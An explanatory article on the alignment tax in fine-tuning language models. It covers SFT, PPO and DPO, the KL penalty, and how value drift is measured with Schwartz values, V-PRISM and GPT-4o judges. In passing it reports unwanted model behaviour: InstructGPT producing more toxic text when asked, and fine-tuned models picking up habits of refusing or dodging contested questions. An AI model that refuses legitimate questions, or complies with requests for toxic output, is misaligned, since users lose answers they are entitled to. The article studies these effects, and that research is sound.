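# The alignment tax in fine-tuning language models: shifted values, invented facts, lost content, and methods to prevent them

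## What is the alignment tax, and what does fine-tuning do to a model?

The alignment tax is what a language model loses in ability, factual accuracy or the values it expresses when developers train it towards an alignment goal or fine-tune it for a task. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its users or designers intend. Fine-tuning means further training a model that already works, on a much smaller and more specialized set of texts. The word "tax" originally meant lower scores on tests of ability, but later writers extended it to other losses, so two papers that report an alignment tax may have measured different things.

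### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model writes fluently and has absorbed a great deal of information, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Suppose someone types, "My father is 78 and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Can he take ibuprofen for his knee?" A pre-trained model may well continue with three similar questions, since web pages often list questions together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, gives a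 real example in which GPT-3, asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, produced more story requests.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first repair. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

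where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ (the literature calls it a policy). The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the example. It is the pre-training objective again with different text, and every token counts alike. A set of medical answers teaches drug facts, and by the same arithmetic it teaches tone, length and an attitude to what the patient wants. Nothing in the formula tells these apart.

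The next stage, preference optimisation, uses comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers then used the rankings to train a reward model, a network $r(x,y)$ that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a single score. Its loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scores into a predicted probability, from 0 to 1, that a person would prefer $y_w$.

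The model then practises against that score. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

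The first term is the reward. The middle term is the KL penalty, and much of the later argument about the tax depends on it. The last term mixes in pre-training text with a weight $\gamma$, which is zero in the plain PPO runs.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. To calculate it here, one divides the probability of each answer the new model gives by its probability under an earlier copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new model's answers. For InstructGPT, the reference policy was the model after SFT. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities everywhere. If, at one point in the answer about ibuprofen, the reference policy gives "may" and "must" a probability of 0.5 each and the new model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence at that point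 is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward such a shift must bring to be worth making.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from over-exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and it suits that purpose well. But it has obvious gaps as a safeguard for values or facts. It penalizes a shift from "may" to "must" exactly as much as an equal shift in probability from "doctor" to "physician", though only the first changes how much choice the answer tells a patient he has. The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. And because the reference policy is the SFT model, any harm that SFT did is already part of the baseline.

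Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets a similar result with less machinery. As Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation and safety failures, summarise it, DPO optimises the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or a PPO stage. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

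The model's log-ratio to the reference policy serves as the reward. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the reference and lowers the rejected answer's, and $\beta$ again controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. SimPO, a later variant, does not use a reference policy.

### How the term changed its meaning

The early worry was that training a model to behave well might make it worse at everything else. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for such a loss before reinforcement learning from human feedback was standard practice. They either gave the model a long prompt of exemplary conversation or trained it to behave as though it had that prompt, a technique called context distillation. Small models got worse at writing code, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters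 got better at it, so the paper describes alignment "bonuses" as well as taxes. Performance fell slightly on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

Ouyang and colleagues then found a clearer tax. After PPO on customers' prompts, their model scored below GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense set HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. This concerned them partly because developers might not adopt a method that makes models noticeably weaker. The extra computation was not a problem, since PPO training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

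Mixing pre-training text into fine-tuning (the $\gamma$ term) recovered more of the lost performance than raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ to hold the model closer to its original behavior. The added text reduced the drops in score on all the tests and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on DROP, translation and a second version of SQuAD. Raising $\beta$ lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference policy made little difference.

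This sense of the term stuck. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines the tax as better preference scores together with worse results on other language tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, put it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

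Here $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests $D_{\text{eval}}$, measured before and after safety training. A positive tax is a loss and a negative one is a bonus. The result depends on the choice of tests (InstructGPT would show a tax on DROP and a bonus on HellaSwag) and on which model counts as "before". The formula uses a pre-trained model, but the experiments start from the "Instruct" versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so they measure the tax from one more round of tuning.

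Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to safety updates that disturb parameters the model's older abilities depend on. Their method removes the part of each update that conflicts with those abilities. They call the KL penalty a soft constraint because it discourages change in general without singling out the changes that do damage. They add that poorly chosen data, a poorly specified objective, excessive refusals, optimiser settings and overly sensitive benchmarks can also contribute.

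In 2026, two groups used the word "tax" for something different, both in the phrase "value alignment tax". Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, study how a model's other values change when someone deliberately raises or lowers one of them. They count any unintended, coordinated change as tax, even a welcome one, because the designer has lost precision. If training a model for security also made it more benevolent, the added benevolence would count as tax. This is a reasonable measure of control, but it no longer measures harm.

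*VISA* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which proposes freezing the base model and training a separate rewriter to adjust its answers, uses "alignment tax" to mean destructive interference between a model's competence and its values, in both directions. Teaching the model new facts can shift its values, which the paper calls value drift, and instilling values in it can make it lose or contradict facts. Value drift reverses the earlier usage, which described the ability InstructGPT lost when its developers trained it for good behaviour. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical texts is training for ability, and may shift the model's values as a result. The abstract of *VISA* lists value drift, hallucination and loss of content as problems caused by such fine-tuning.

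### Three costs in one medical answer

In the invented case of the father with the bad knee, a model that has been through SFT and preference optimisation might give roughly the following answer, which is also invented. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer, but if he takes it regularly, his clinic should check his blood more often because it can strengthen warfarin's effect. It is up to him, with his doctor's advice, to decide how much pain he is willing to put up with.

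A company then fine-tunes the model on medical examination questions. The model's new answer is shorter: he must not take ibuprofen, because it weakens warfarin and lets clots form, and he should take paracetamol and do as his doctor says.

The second answer gives the father an order where the first left him a decision. This is a shift from self-direction towards conformity in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten basic human values. The second answer also contains a falsehood, since the danger of the combination is bleeding, not clots, and it omits the advice about extra blood tests.

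These costs are separate, so correcting the sentence about clots would not fix the bossy tone or restore the missing advice. A line-by-line check of the corrected answer would find no errors, because an omission doesn't add a false sentence. A multiple-choice exam would detect none of the three costs, since both answers recommend paracetamol over ibuprofen. On such a test, the subtraction that Sun and colleagues propose would give zero.

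"Hallucination" also covers two different faults. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as plausible output that is inconsistent with the input, the context or factual information. Output can therefore be factually false, like the sentence about clots, or unsupported by its source. For example, a model summarising a leaflet on warfarin might add that gentle exercise helps an arthritic knee, which is true but not supported by the leaflet. Conversely, if the leaflet misprints a dose, a faithful summary can repeat the error, and checking the summary against the leaflet will not catch it.

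Ouyang and colleagues distinguished unsupported additions from false claims about the world, and used "hallucination" only for the former. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. They measured truthfulness about the world with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In their introduction, they report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, they more modestly describe small but significant improvements, with the smallest model slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart. Fine-tuning reduced both faults in most of their models, but it may increase them depending on the training.

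### The values that were there before

Value drift is a change from a model's pre-set values, the ones it expressed before a given round of fine-tuning. These are whatever earlier training left in the model, and they aren't necessarily good, though Chen and colleagues write in *VISA* of fine-tuning corrupting a "carefully calibrated value system". Ouyang and colleagues describe where the values came from for InstructGPT. Most of the contractors who labelled its training data were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had picked from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the group was biased towards those employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that these were the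 right people to ask.

That process also left the model with some dispositions that nobody would want to keep. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's because it had learned to follow instructions. A method that perfectly preserved InstructGPT's dispositions would preserve this one too. Low drift shows only that a model changed little, so we need a separate argument that its original dispositions were worth preserving.

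### Whether the tax is inevitable

*VISA* states in its abstract that fine-tuning for value alignment "inevitably incurs an alignment tax". As initial evidence, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on mathematics, medicine and law and found that the models' expressed values shifted. This experiment can show that drift happens, but not that it must happen whatever the data and method, or that it will always be large enough to matter.

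Ulurmak and Kurban, who surveyed 373 primary studies, are more cautious. They point out that the studies usually cited as evidence of an alignment tax measure different aspects of the trade-off. They conclude from these studies that there is reason to measure safety, fit with preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that usefulness has to fall. Older results support them on the tax on ability. Askell and colleagues' larger models improved at coding, and InstructGPT ended up beating GPT-3 on one of the tests where it had at first done worse.

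The two positions partly address different problems, since the survey is about lost usefulness and *VISA* is mostly about values, facts and content. Almost any training will shift some value a little, so if every shift counts, as it does for Chen and Shen, the claim that the tax is "inevitable" is close to trivially true. The claim is much less plausible for serious losses, where the survey's advice seems the better starting point.

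## How are a language model's values measured?

To show that fine-tuning changed a model's values, researchers have to score the model before and after training and calculate the difference. Most take a list of values from social science, collect the model's responses to questions or situations, and convert those responses into numbers, often using a second model. Some of the difficulties with this method arise because the lists come from research on people.

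### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz treats a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations and guides a person's choices. His theory includes ten values. The table follows Chen and colleagues' summary in *VISA*. For each value, it adds an invented remark that might appear in an answer about the father's knee.

| Value | Goal | Possible remark |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | "How much pain to put up with is his decision." |
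| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | "He could try tai chi, just for a change." |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and comfort | "He deserves to enjoy his afternoons." |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | "With practice he'll outpace his friends on the stairs." |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | "Insist on seeing the senior consultant." |
| Security | Safety and stability | "Avoid anything that could cause a bleed." |
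| Conformity | Restraint, keeping to rules and expectations | "He should do as his doctor says." |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | "His grandparents' remedy, rest and warmth, is still a good one." |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | "Offer to drive him to the clinic." |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | "Everyone on warfarin should have free blood tests." |

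The list forms a circle, with its two ends, universalism and self-direction, next to each other. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides conflict. One axis of the circle runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022) calls the conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism "near-universal".

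Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites findings from 82 countries in support of the theory. Individuals differ substantially in which values they put first, but the average ranking is similar in most societies. Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* describes four questionnaires for measuring people's values, one of which the European Social Survey uses as its Human Values Scale.

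The theory is largely about priorities. Most people approve of both safety and freedom, but they differ in which one they will give up when they can't have both. A test that scores each value separately may miss these priorities. A model could score well on both security and self-direction, and we still wouldn't know what it would tell a patient who wants to take a risk.

### The Inglehart–Welzel axes

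The second scheme comes from the World Values Survey, an international poll whose latest wave (2017–2022) has about 95,000 valid respondents. Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used two axes to map the differences between societies. At the traditional end of the first axis, people stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. At the secular-rational end, they care less about these and more readily accept social change. At the survival end of the second axis, people put economic and physical security first and tend to have low trust and be suspicious of outsiders. At the self-expression end, they value environmental protection, tolerance and a say in political decisions.

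Each axis combines attitudes that tend to occur together in whole societies but need not occur together in a single answer. For example, advice to build up an emergency fund prioritizes economic security without expressing hostility to foreigners, yet both attitudes count towards "survival".

### Stances on contested topics

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) infer a model's values from the side it takes on contested questions. They started with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, and used GPT-4o to reword any statements as questions. A clustering program sorted the questions into 22 groups by similarity, and the researchers kept 11 on which people's values clearly differ, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o then screened out questions that didn't involve values, and the researchers drew 50 at random from each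 group to form V-PRISM, a set of 550 questions.

The model under test answers each question five times, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o reads the question, the answer and the name of the topic, and classifies the answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral. Bhatia and colleagues record the probability GPT-4o gives each label, so an ambivalent answer might count as 0.6 support, 0.4 neutral and 0 oppose. They average these probabilities over the five answers and then over the topic's questions. In symbols, the value of model $\theta$ on topic $T$ is a list of three numbers,

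$$v_\theta(T) = E_{x \in X_T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[p(s \mid x, y, T)\big], \qquad s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}$$

where $X_T$ is the set of questions on the topic, $y$ is an answer and $p$ is the classifier's probability for stance $s$.

The classifier judges the stance towards the topic, so "Yes, we should stop all immigration" counts as opposing immigration even though it agrees with the question. But this works only when the topic has two clear sides. One of the eleven topics is "family and relationship values", which defenders of traditional marriage and defenders of same-sex couples could both claim to support.

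GPT-4o's instructions also define "neutral" to include both answers that take neither side and answers that avoid expressing a stance. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, a training set of real chatbot conversations, and found that 62% were refusals or near-refusals, while 38% discussed the issue in a balanced way. A model that learns to avoid questions about abortion would therefore look much like one that learns to present both sides fairly.

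### Drift magnitude and drift time

Given two checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training), Bhatia and colleagues define the drift magnitude for each stance as the later probability minus the earlier one:

$$M_s(t, t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

For example, a hypothetical model's answers on immigration might score 0.30 support, 0.50 neutral and 0.20 oppose before fine-tuning, and 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 afterwards. The drift magnitudes are then +0.15, −0.05 and −0.10, which add up to zero because the three probabilities always add up to one. On average, the model has become more favourable to immigration, with opposition falling more than neutrality.

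The average rise of 0.15 might come from a small increase in support for immigration on all 50 questions, or from seven or eight questions on which the model went from never supporting it to always supporting it. The smaller changes may also be noise. If the probability of a neutral answer varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.35, the average over 50 questions has a margin of error of about ±0.10. Asking the same questions before and after fine-tuning narrows the margin for the difference, but a change of −0.05 on one topic could still be due to chance.

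Drift time measures how early in a training stage a stance's probability nears its highest or lowest value. It is the fraction of the stage's training steps taken before the probability first falls within the 95% confidence interval of that value. If the stage lasts 1,000 steps and the probability of support first gets that close to its peak at step 100, the drift time is 0.10.

The two measures can refer to different points in training. Support might start at 0.30, climb to 0.60 halfway through training, and fall back to 0.45 by the end. The drift magnitude would be +0.15, because it compares only the endpoints, while the drift time would describe the climb to 0.60. Only the full curve shows both the rise and the fall, and Bhatia and colleagues plot it for some of their models.

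### Choosing between two answers

In *VISA*, Chen and colleagues measure value drift by comparing the model's answers with fixed reference answers. They use 60 questions, each assigned to one of four dimensions: traditional against secular-rational values, survival against self-expression, collectivism against individualism, and traditional against progressive gender roles. The model answers each question 20 times. GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference and picks the one that is, for example, more secular-rational. The win rate for a question is the share of valid judgements that favour the model's answer, so 13 out of 20 valid judgements give a win rate of 0.65. The score for a dimension is the average win rate over its questions.

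A win rate measures how often an answer beats the reference, but not by how much. A model whose answers are always slightly more individualistic than the reference scores 1.0, and fine-tuning that makes it far more individualistic can't raise the score. GPT-4o also can't call a tie, so it has to choose even when the two answers differ only in style.

Chen and colleagues sample the 20 answers at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps a model close to its most probable wording. Many of the answers will therefore be near-copies, so they provide less information than 20 varied answers would, and a question's win rate will tend towards 0 or 1. If the 60 questions divide evenly, each dimension has 15, and one question whose win rate flips between 0 and 1 moves the dimension's score by about 0.07.

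The tested model's answer always comes first in the pair, so any bias GPT-4o has towards the first answer would inflate every win rate. Subtracting the score before fine-tuning from the score after would cancel much of this inflation, but not for questions where the answers are so similar that their order decides the outcome. Judging each pair again in the opposite order would have revealed any such bias. The paper also combines the results into a single drift figure without giving the formula, so readers can't tell whether it adds up the sizes of the changes on all four dimensions or allows a rise on one to offset a fall on another.

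### Rating actions in everyday scenes

Chen and Shen describe a situation and an action to the model and ask it for a rating from 1 to 5, rather than an opinion or advice. In one situation, David, a stay-at-home father, is making pancakes while his wife rushes to get ready for work. One action has him pour on plenty of maple syrup and savour it, which expresses hedonism. In another, he ignores his wish for a warm cup of coffee and looks after the children, which suppresses hedonism.

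The full set has 264 scenes, two for each pairing of 12 countries with 11 social topics. For each scene and each of 56 small values, such as "wealth", "politeness" and "enjoying life", GPT-4o-mini wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 actions. Each small value belongs to one of Schwartz's ten broad values.

To score an item, Chen and Shen convert the rating $r$ into a number $\phi(r)$, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They then multiply by a sign $\sigma$, which is +1 if the action supports the small value $u$ and −1 if it violates it:

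$$e(u \mid s,a) = \sigma(a,u)\,\phi(r)$$

Here $s$ is the scene and $a$ is the action. A rating of 4 for the syrup gives +0.5 for hedonism, and a rating of 4 for the forgone coffee gives −0.5. A model that approves of everything therefore scores near zero, which is a sensible guard against agreeableness. The score for each of Schwartz's values is the average over its small values. Hedonism has two of these and universalism has nine, so changing one rating by one point moves that scene's hedonism score by 0.25 and its universalism score by less than 0.06.

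If a scene hints at the right thing to do, the ratings will partly reflect the hint. Chen and Shen recruited 27 people to check a sample of 54 items, with three people rating each. On a five-point scale, the raters gave the actions 4.20 for expressing the intended value but gave the scenes only 2.97 for neutrality. At least two of the three raters took the same view of a scene's neutrality (agree, neutral or disagree) in 67% of cases, compared with the 78% expected if each rater had picked one of the three options at random. The sample is too small to make much of the shortfall, but the 67% is no evidence that people could agree on which scenes were neutral.

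### Predicting a value vector

Chen and colleagues trained the value detector in *VISA* on labels from GPT-4o. Given a question and an answer, it predicts ten numbers between −1 and 1, one for each of Schwartz's values. A number is positive if the answer promotes the value, negative if the answer opposes it, and zero if it does neither. The detector might score the first answer about ibuprofen 0.5 on self-direction and 0 on conformity, and the fine-tuned model's answer −0.5 and 1. Subtracting the first answer's scores from the second's would show a drift of −1 on self-direction and +1 on conformity.

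Once trained, a detector takes little enough compute to run on every answer a model writes during training. It scores individual texts, so a model's score has to be an average over many answers, and that average depends on the questions. A model will probably score higher on security when the questions are about drug interactions than when they are about holidays.

### Does a score reflect a settled disposition?

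When people say that someone values honesty, they usually mean that the person will behave honestly in situations nobody has tested. None of these instruments measures that directly. Bhatia and colleagues treat values as hidden and stances as their visible expression, and use the average stance to approximate the underlying value. Chen and Shen measure only value states, which are judgements in particular situations, and do not infer value traits, which are lasting dispositions, a distinction they take from psychology.

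Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that models have a stable core of values. They gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries and placed the answers in the same ten-dimensional space of Schwartz values as World Values Survey respondents. The leading models clustered tightly, mostly outside the range of human national groups. The average distance from the global human mean was 0.98 for closed-source models and 0.75 for open-source models, compared with a human baseline of 0.53.

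The clusters are good evidence that the answers aren't random, but weaker evidence that models have values in the human sense. Developers train chatbots to sound positive and helpful, so a model might endorse many appealing statements. That would place it far from most people on this map, regardless of what it did when two of the values conflicted. A better test would be whether a model's position on the map predicts the advice it gives in ordinary conversations.

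A patient who reads a bossy answer is affected by the values it expresses, whether or not they reflect anything lasting in the model. But the distinction between expressed and lasting values matters a great deal if a developer wants to conclude from 550 questions on politics and ethics that the model's medical advice hasn't changed.

### How much depends on the prompt

Zhang and colleagues also found that context changes the scores. Before asking the survey questions, they described situations with increasing economic pressure, social norms, community risk or social hierarchy. Prompts about norms significantly changed the scores on eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy changed six. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most easily, while those for universalism and benevolence barely changed.

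Asking the models to reason step by step before answering also raised the average hedonism score by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, and lowered power by 0.014. It made the models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical pressure but 13% more responsive to risk. If a company tests a model without reasoning before fine-tuning and with reasoning afterwards, some of the measured drift will come from the reasoning rather than the fine-tuning.

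Repeating the same prompt can also change the answer. Zhang and colleagues report that, when asked to predict which emoji went with a tweet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers across five runs for over half the queries, even at a low temperature. This shows that models' answers can vary on subjective tasks, but it doesn't measure the error rate of a value questionnaire.

V-PRISM has a problem when the "before" model has only been pre-trained. Such a model may not answer questions, so Bhatia and colleagues add the word "Response:" to its prompts, which means the two measurements use different prompts. If the model still rambles or lists more questions, the most natural label for the classifier to give is "neutral". Some of the measured change between a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned successor may therefore reflect the model learning to answer questions. Comparisons between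 two models that both follow instructions mostly avoid this problem.

### The judge's own leanings

GPT-4o classifies the stances in V-PRISM, picks the winners in *VISA*'s comparisons, and supplied the labels for *VISA*'s detector. If all three measures gave the same result for a model, that might only reflect GPT-4o's judgment.

Bhatia and colleagues made the most thorough check of the judge, GPT-4o. Two of them reviewed 100 answers alongside GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 92% of the labels. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%, and seeing the labels may have made the reviewers more inclined to accept them. The researchers also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 answers. Its labels matched GPT-4o's for 93.38% of them, and the two models' probabilities had a correlation of 0.89. The results therefore probably don't depend on a quirk of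 GPT-4o, though the two models could share a bias.

Neither percentage accounts for agreement by chance. If three-quarters of the answers were neutral, two judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would still agree about 60% of the time. Agreement above 90% is well above that, but it's less impressive than it would be if chance agreement were zero.

Systematic bias in the judge is a bigger worry than random mistakes when fine-tuning changes something the judge reacts to. Random mistakes are about as common before fine-tuning as after, so they mostly average out. But if a model's answers become shorter and blunter, and GPT-4o tends to read bluntness as taking sides, the neutral score will fall even though the model's position hasn't changed. Checking the judge's accuracy separately on the answers from before and after fine-tuning would reveal this. Chen and colleagues don't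 report any human check of the judge for the pairwise comparisons in *VISA*, so their drift scores are harder to trust than Bhatia and colleagues'.

### Would the instruments agree?

The advice about ibuprofen changed from leaving the father a decision to giving him an order, and each instrument would probably measure that change differently. V-PRISM has no questions about medicine, so it would detect the change only if the new deference to authority also affected answers on topics such as abortion or the death penalty. *VISA*'s judge might detect it if one of its questions invited similar advice, because its definition of traditional values includes deference to authority. The detector, given the two answers, should show more conformity and less self-direction. Chen and Shen's ratings might or might not change, since a model can start giving orders to patients and still rate David's breakfast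 as before.

The instruments don't share a scale. A drift of 0.10 means a change in the probability of a stance for Bhatia and colleagues, a change in the share of comparisons won on one of *VISA*'s dimensions, and a tenth of the distance from neutral to full support on the detector's scale. Even within *VISA*, the drift experiments use the four dimensions while the rewriter targets Schwartz's ten values, and Chen and colleagues give no conversion between them. A model could therefore have a low drift score on the four dimensions despite a large change in, say, benevolence, which none of the four was designed to measure.

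## Does fine-tuning on ordinary data change a model's values?

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can change the values a model expresses, sometimes within the first tenth of training. The most detailed evidence comes from *Value Drifts*, in which Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of four models through SFT and then preference optimisation. The cause is less clear, especially when the training data covers a subject like algebra and contains no opinions.

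### Two datasets, two sets of stances

Bhatia and colleagues used four models that had only been pre-trained: Llama-3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. They fine-tuned one copy of each on WildChat and another on Alpaca, updating every parameter over three passes through the data. The WildChat data contained about 256,000 examples from real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. The Alpaca data contained about 47,000 instructions with answers, which an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 human-written examples. Developers mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions.

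Fine-tuning on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within 9% of training, about as early as the experiment could detect, since the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 of roughly 6,000 steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca barely changed its probability of a neutral answer (+0.01) but raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15, so its probability of opposing immigration must have fallen by about 0.16. The other models and topics broadly followed the same pattern, with more neutrality after WildChat and more support after Alpaca.

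The researchers then checked whether the training data had the same leanings as the models, and found that it did. They picked out training examples that closely resembled V-PRISM's questions and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67% supported the topic.

This comparison covers only two datasets, which also differ in size, in the questions people asked and in the model that wrote the answers. Size probably doesn't explain the result, because WildChat had most of its effect on neutrality by about step 500, while Alpaca had almost none after all of its roughly 1,100 steps. A cleaner test would keep WildChat's questions and replace only the answers.

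The 0.38 is hard to interpret as a change of values, because a pre-trained model's rambling can count as neutral. This matters less when comparing the two datasets, because both copies of Llama-3-3B started out identical and their changes in neutrality differed by 0.37. Most of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals or near-refusals, so some of the new neutrality is probably a habit of declining to answer.

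None of this showed up in ordinary tests of ability. Bhatia and colleagues ran the fine-tuned models on MMLU, HellaSwag, GPQA and PIQA, which test knowledge, common sense and scientific reasoning, and found no decline. A developer who checked only for an alignment tax in the original sense, a loss of ability, would have concluded that the training had done no harm.

### Preference optimisation on standard data

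Bhatia and colleagues next trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO or SimPO on one of two popular sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. Answers in UltraFeedback are rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions, and those in HH-RLHF are judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift", and write in their abstract that it "rarely realigns" the values set by SFT.

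Their own figures for UltraFeedback are less reassuring. The table gives the change in the probability of support, apparently for Llama-3-3B after WildChat.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca, which Bhatia and colleagues count as evidence that SFT shapes values. SimPO also lowered neutrality on immigration by 0.17. If this is the same model that gained 0.38 in neutrality from WildChat, SimPO undid nearly half of that gain. With only 50 questions per topic, the small entries could easily be noise, but 0.27 probably isn't. A fairer summary would be that preference optimisation on this data moved values less than WildChat did and about as much as Alpaca.

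*Value Drifts* attributes this to how little the chosen and rejected answers disagree about values. In most pairs from the two datasets, both answers took almost the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration, a DPO update should do little to change the model's stance on it.

This explanation fits the small shifts well but the large ones poorly. Perhaps a preference for helpful answers led the model to answer some questions that it had learned from WildChat to refuse. An answer to a question about fighting climate change will usually favour fighting it, so support would rise even though no pair in the data contrasted one view with another. Counting refusals before and after training on the pairs could test this.

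### Pairs that disagree about values

Bhatia and colleagues created their own preference pairs to test what preference optimisation can do when the two answers in a pair express opposing values. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write two answers to each, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. For example, when asked how to handle violent criminals, it wrote one answer that called the death penalty just and necessary and another that rejected it because courts can convict the wrong person. The researchers trained models twice on the pairs, first with the supporting answers as the preferred ones and then with the labels reversed.

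The table shows how far Llama-3-3B, after SFT on WildChat, moved towards the stance that the training favoured.

| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
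| Climate change action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO can overturn what SFT taught. After training on the opposing answers, the model opposed abortion with a probability of at least 0.90. Both runs used the same prompts and answers and differed only in the labels, so this is good evidence that the stances in the preference data caused the shift. The method failed on at least one topic, racism, where DPO training towards the opposing answers raised opposition by 0.15 and support by 0.18. This suggests a problem with the answers or with GPT-4o's labels.

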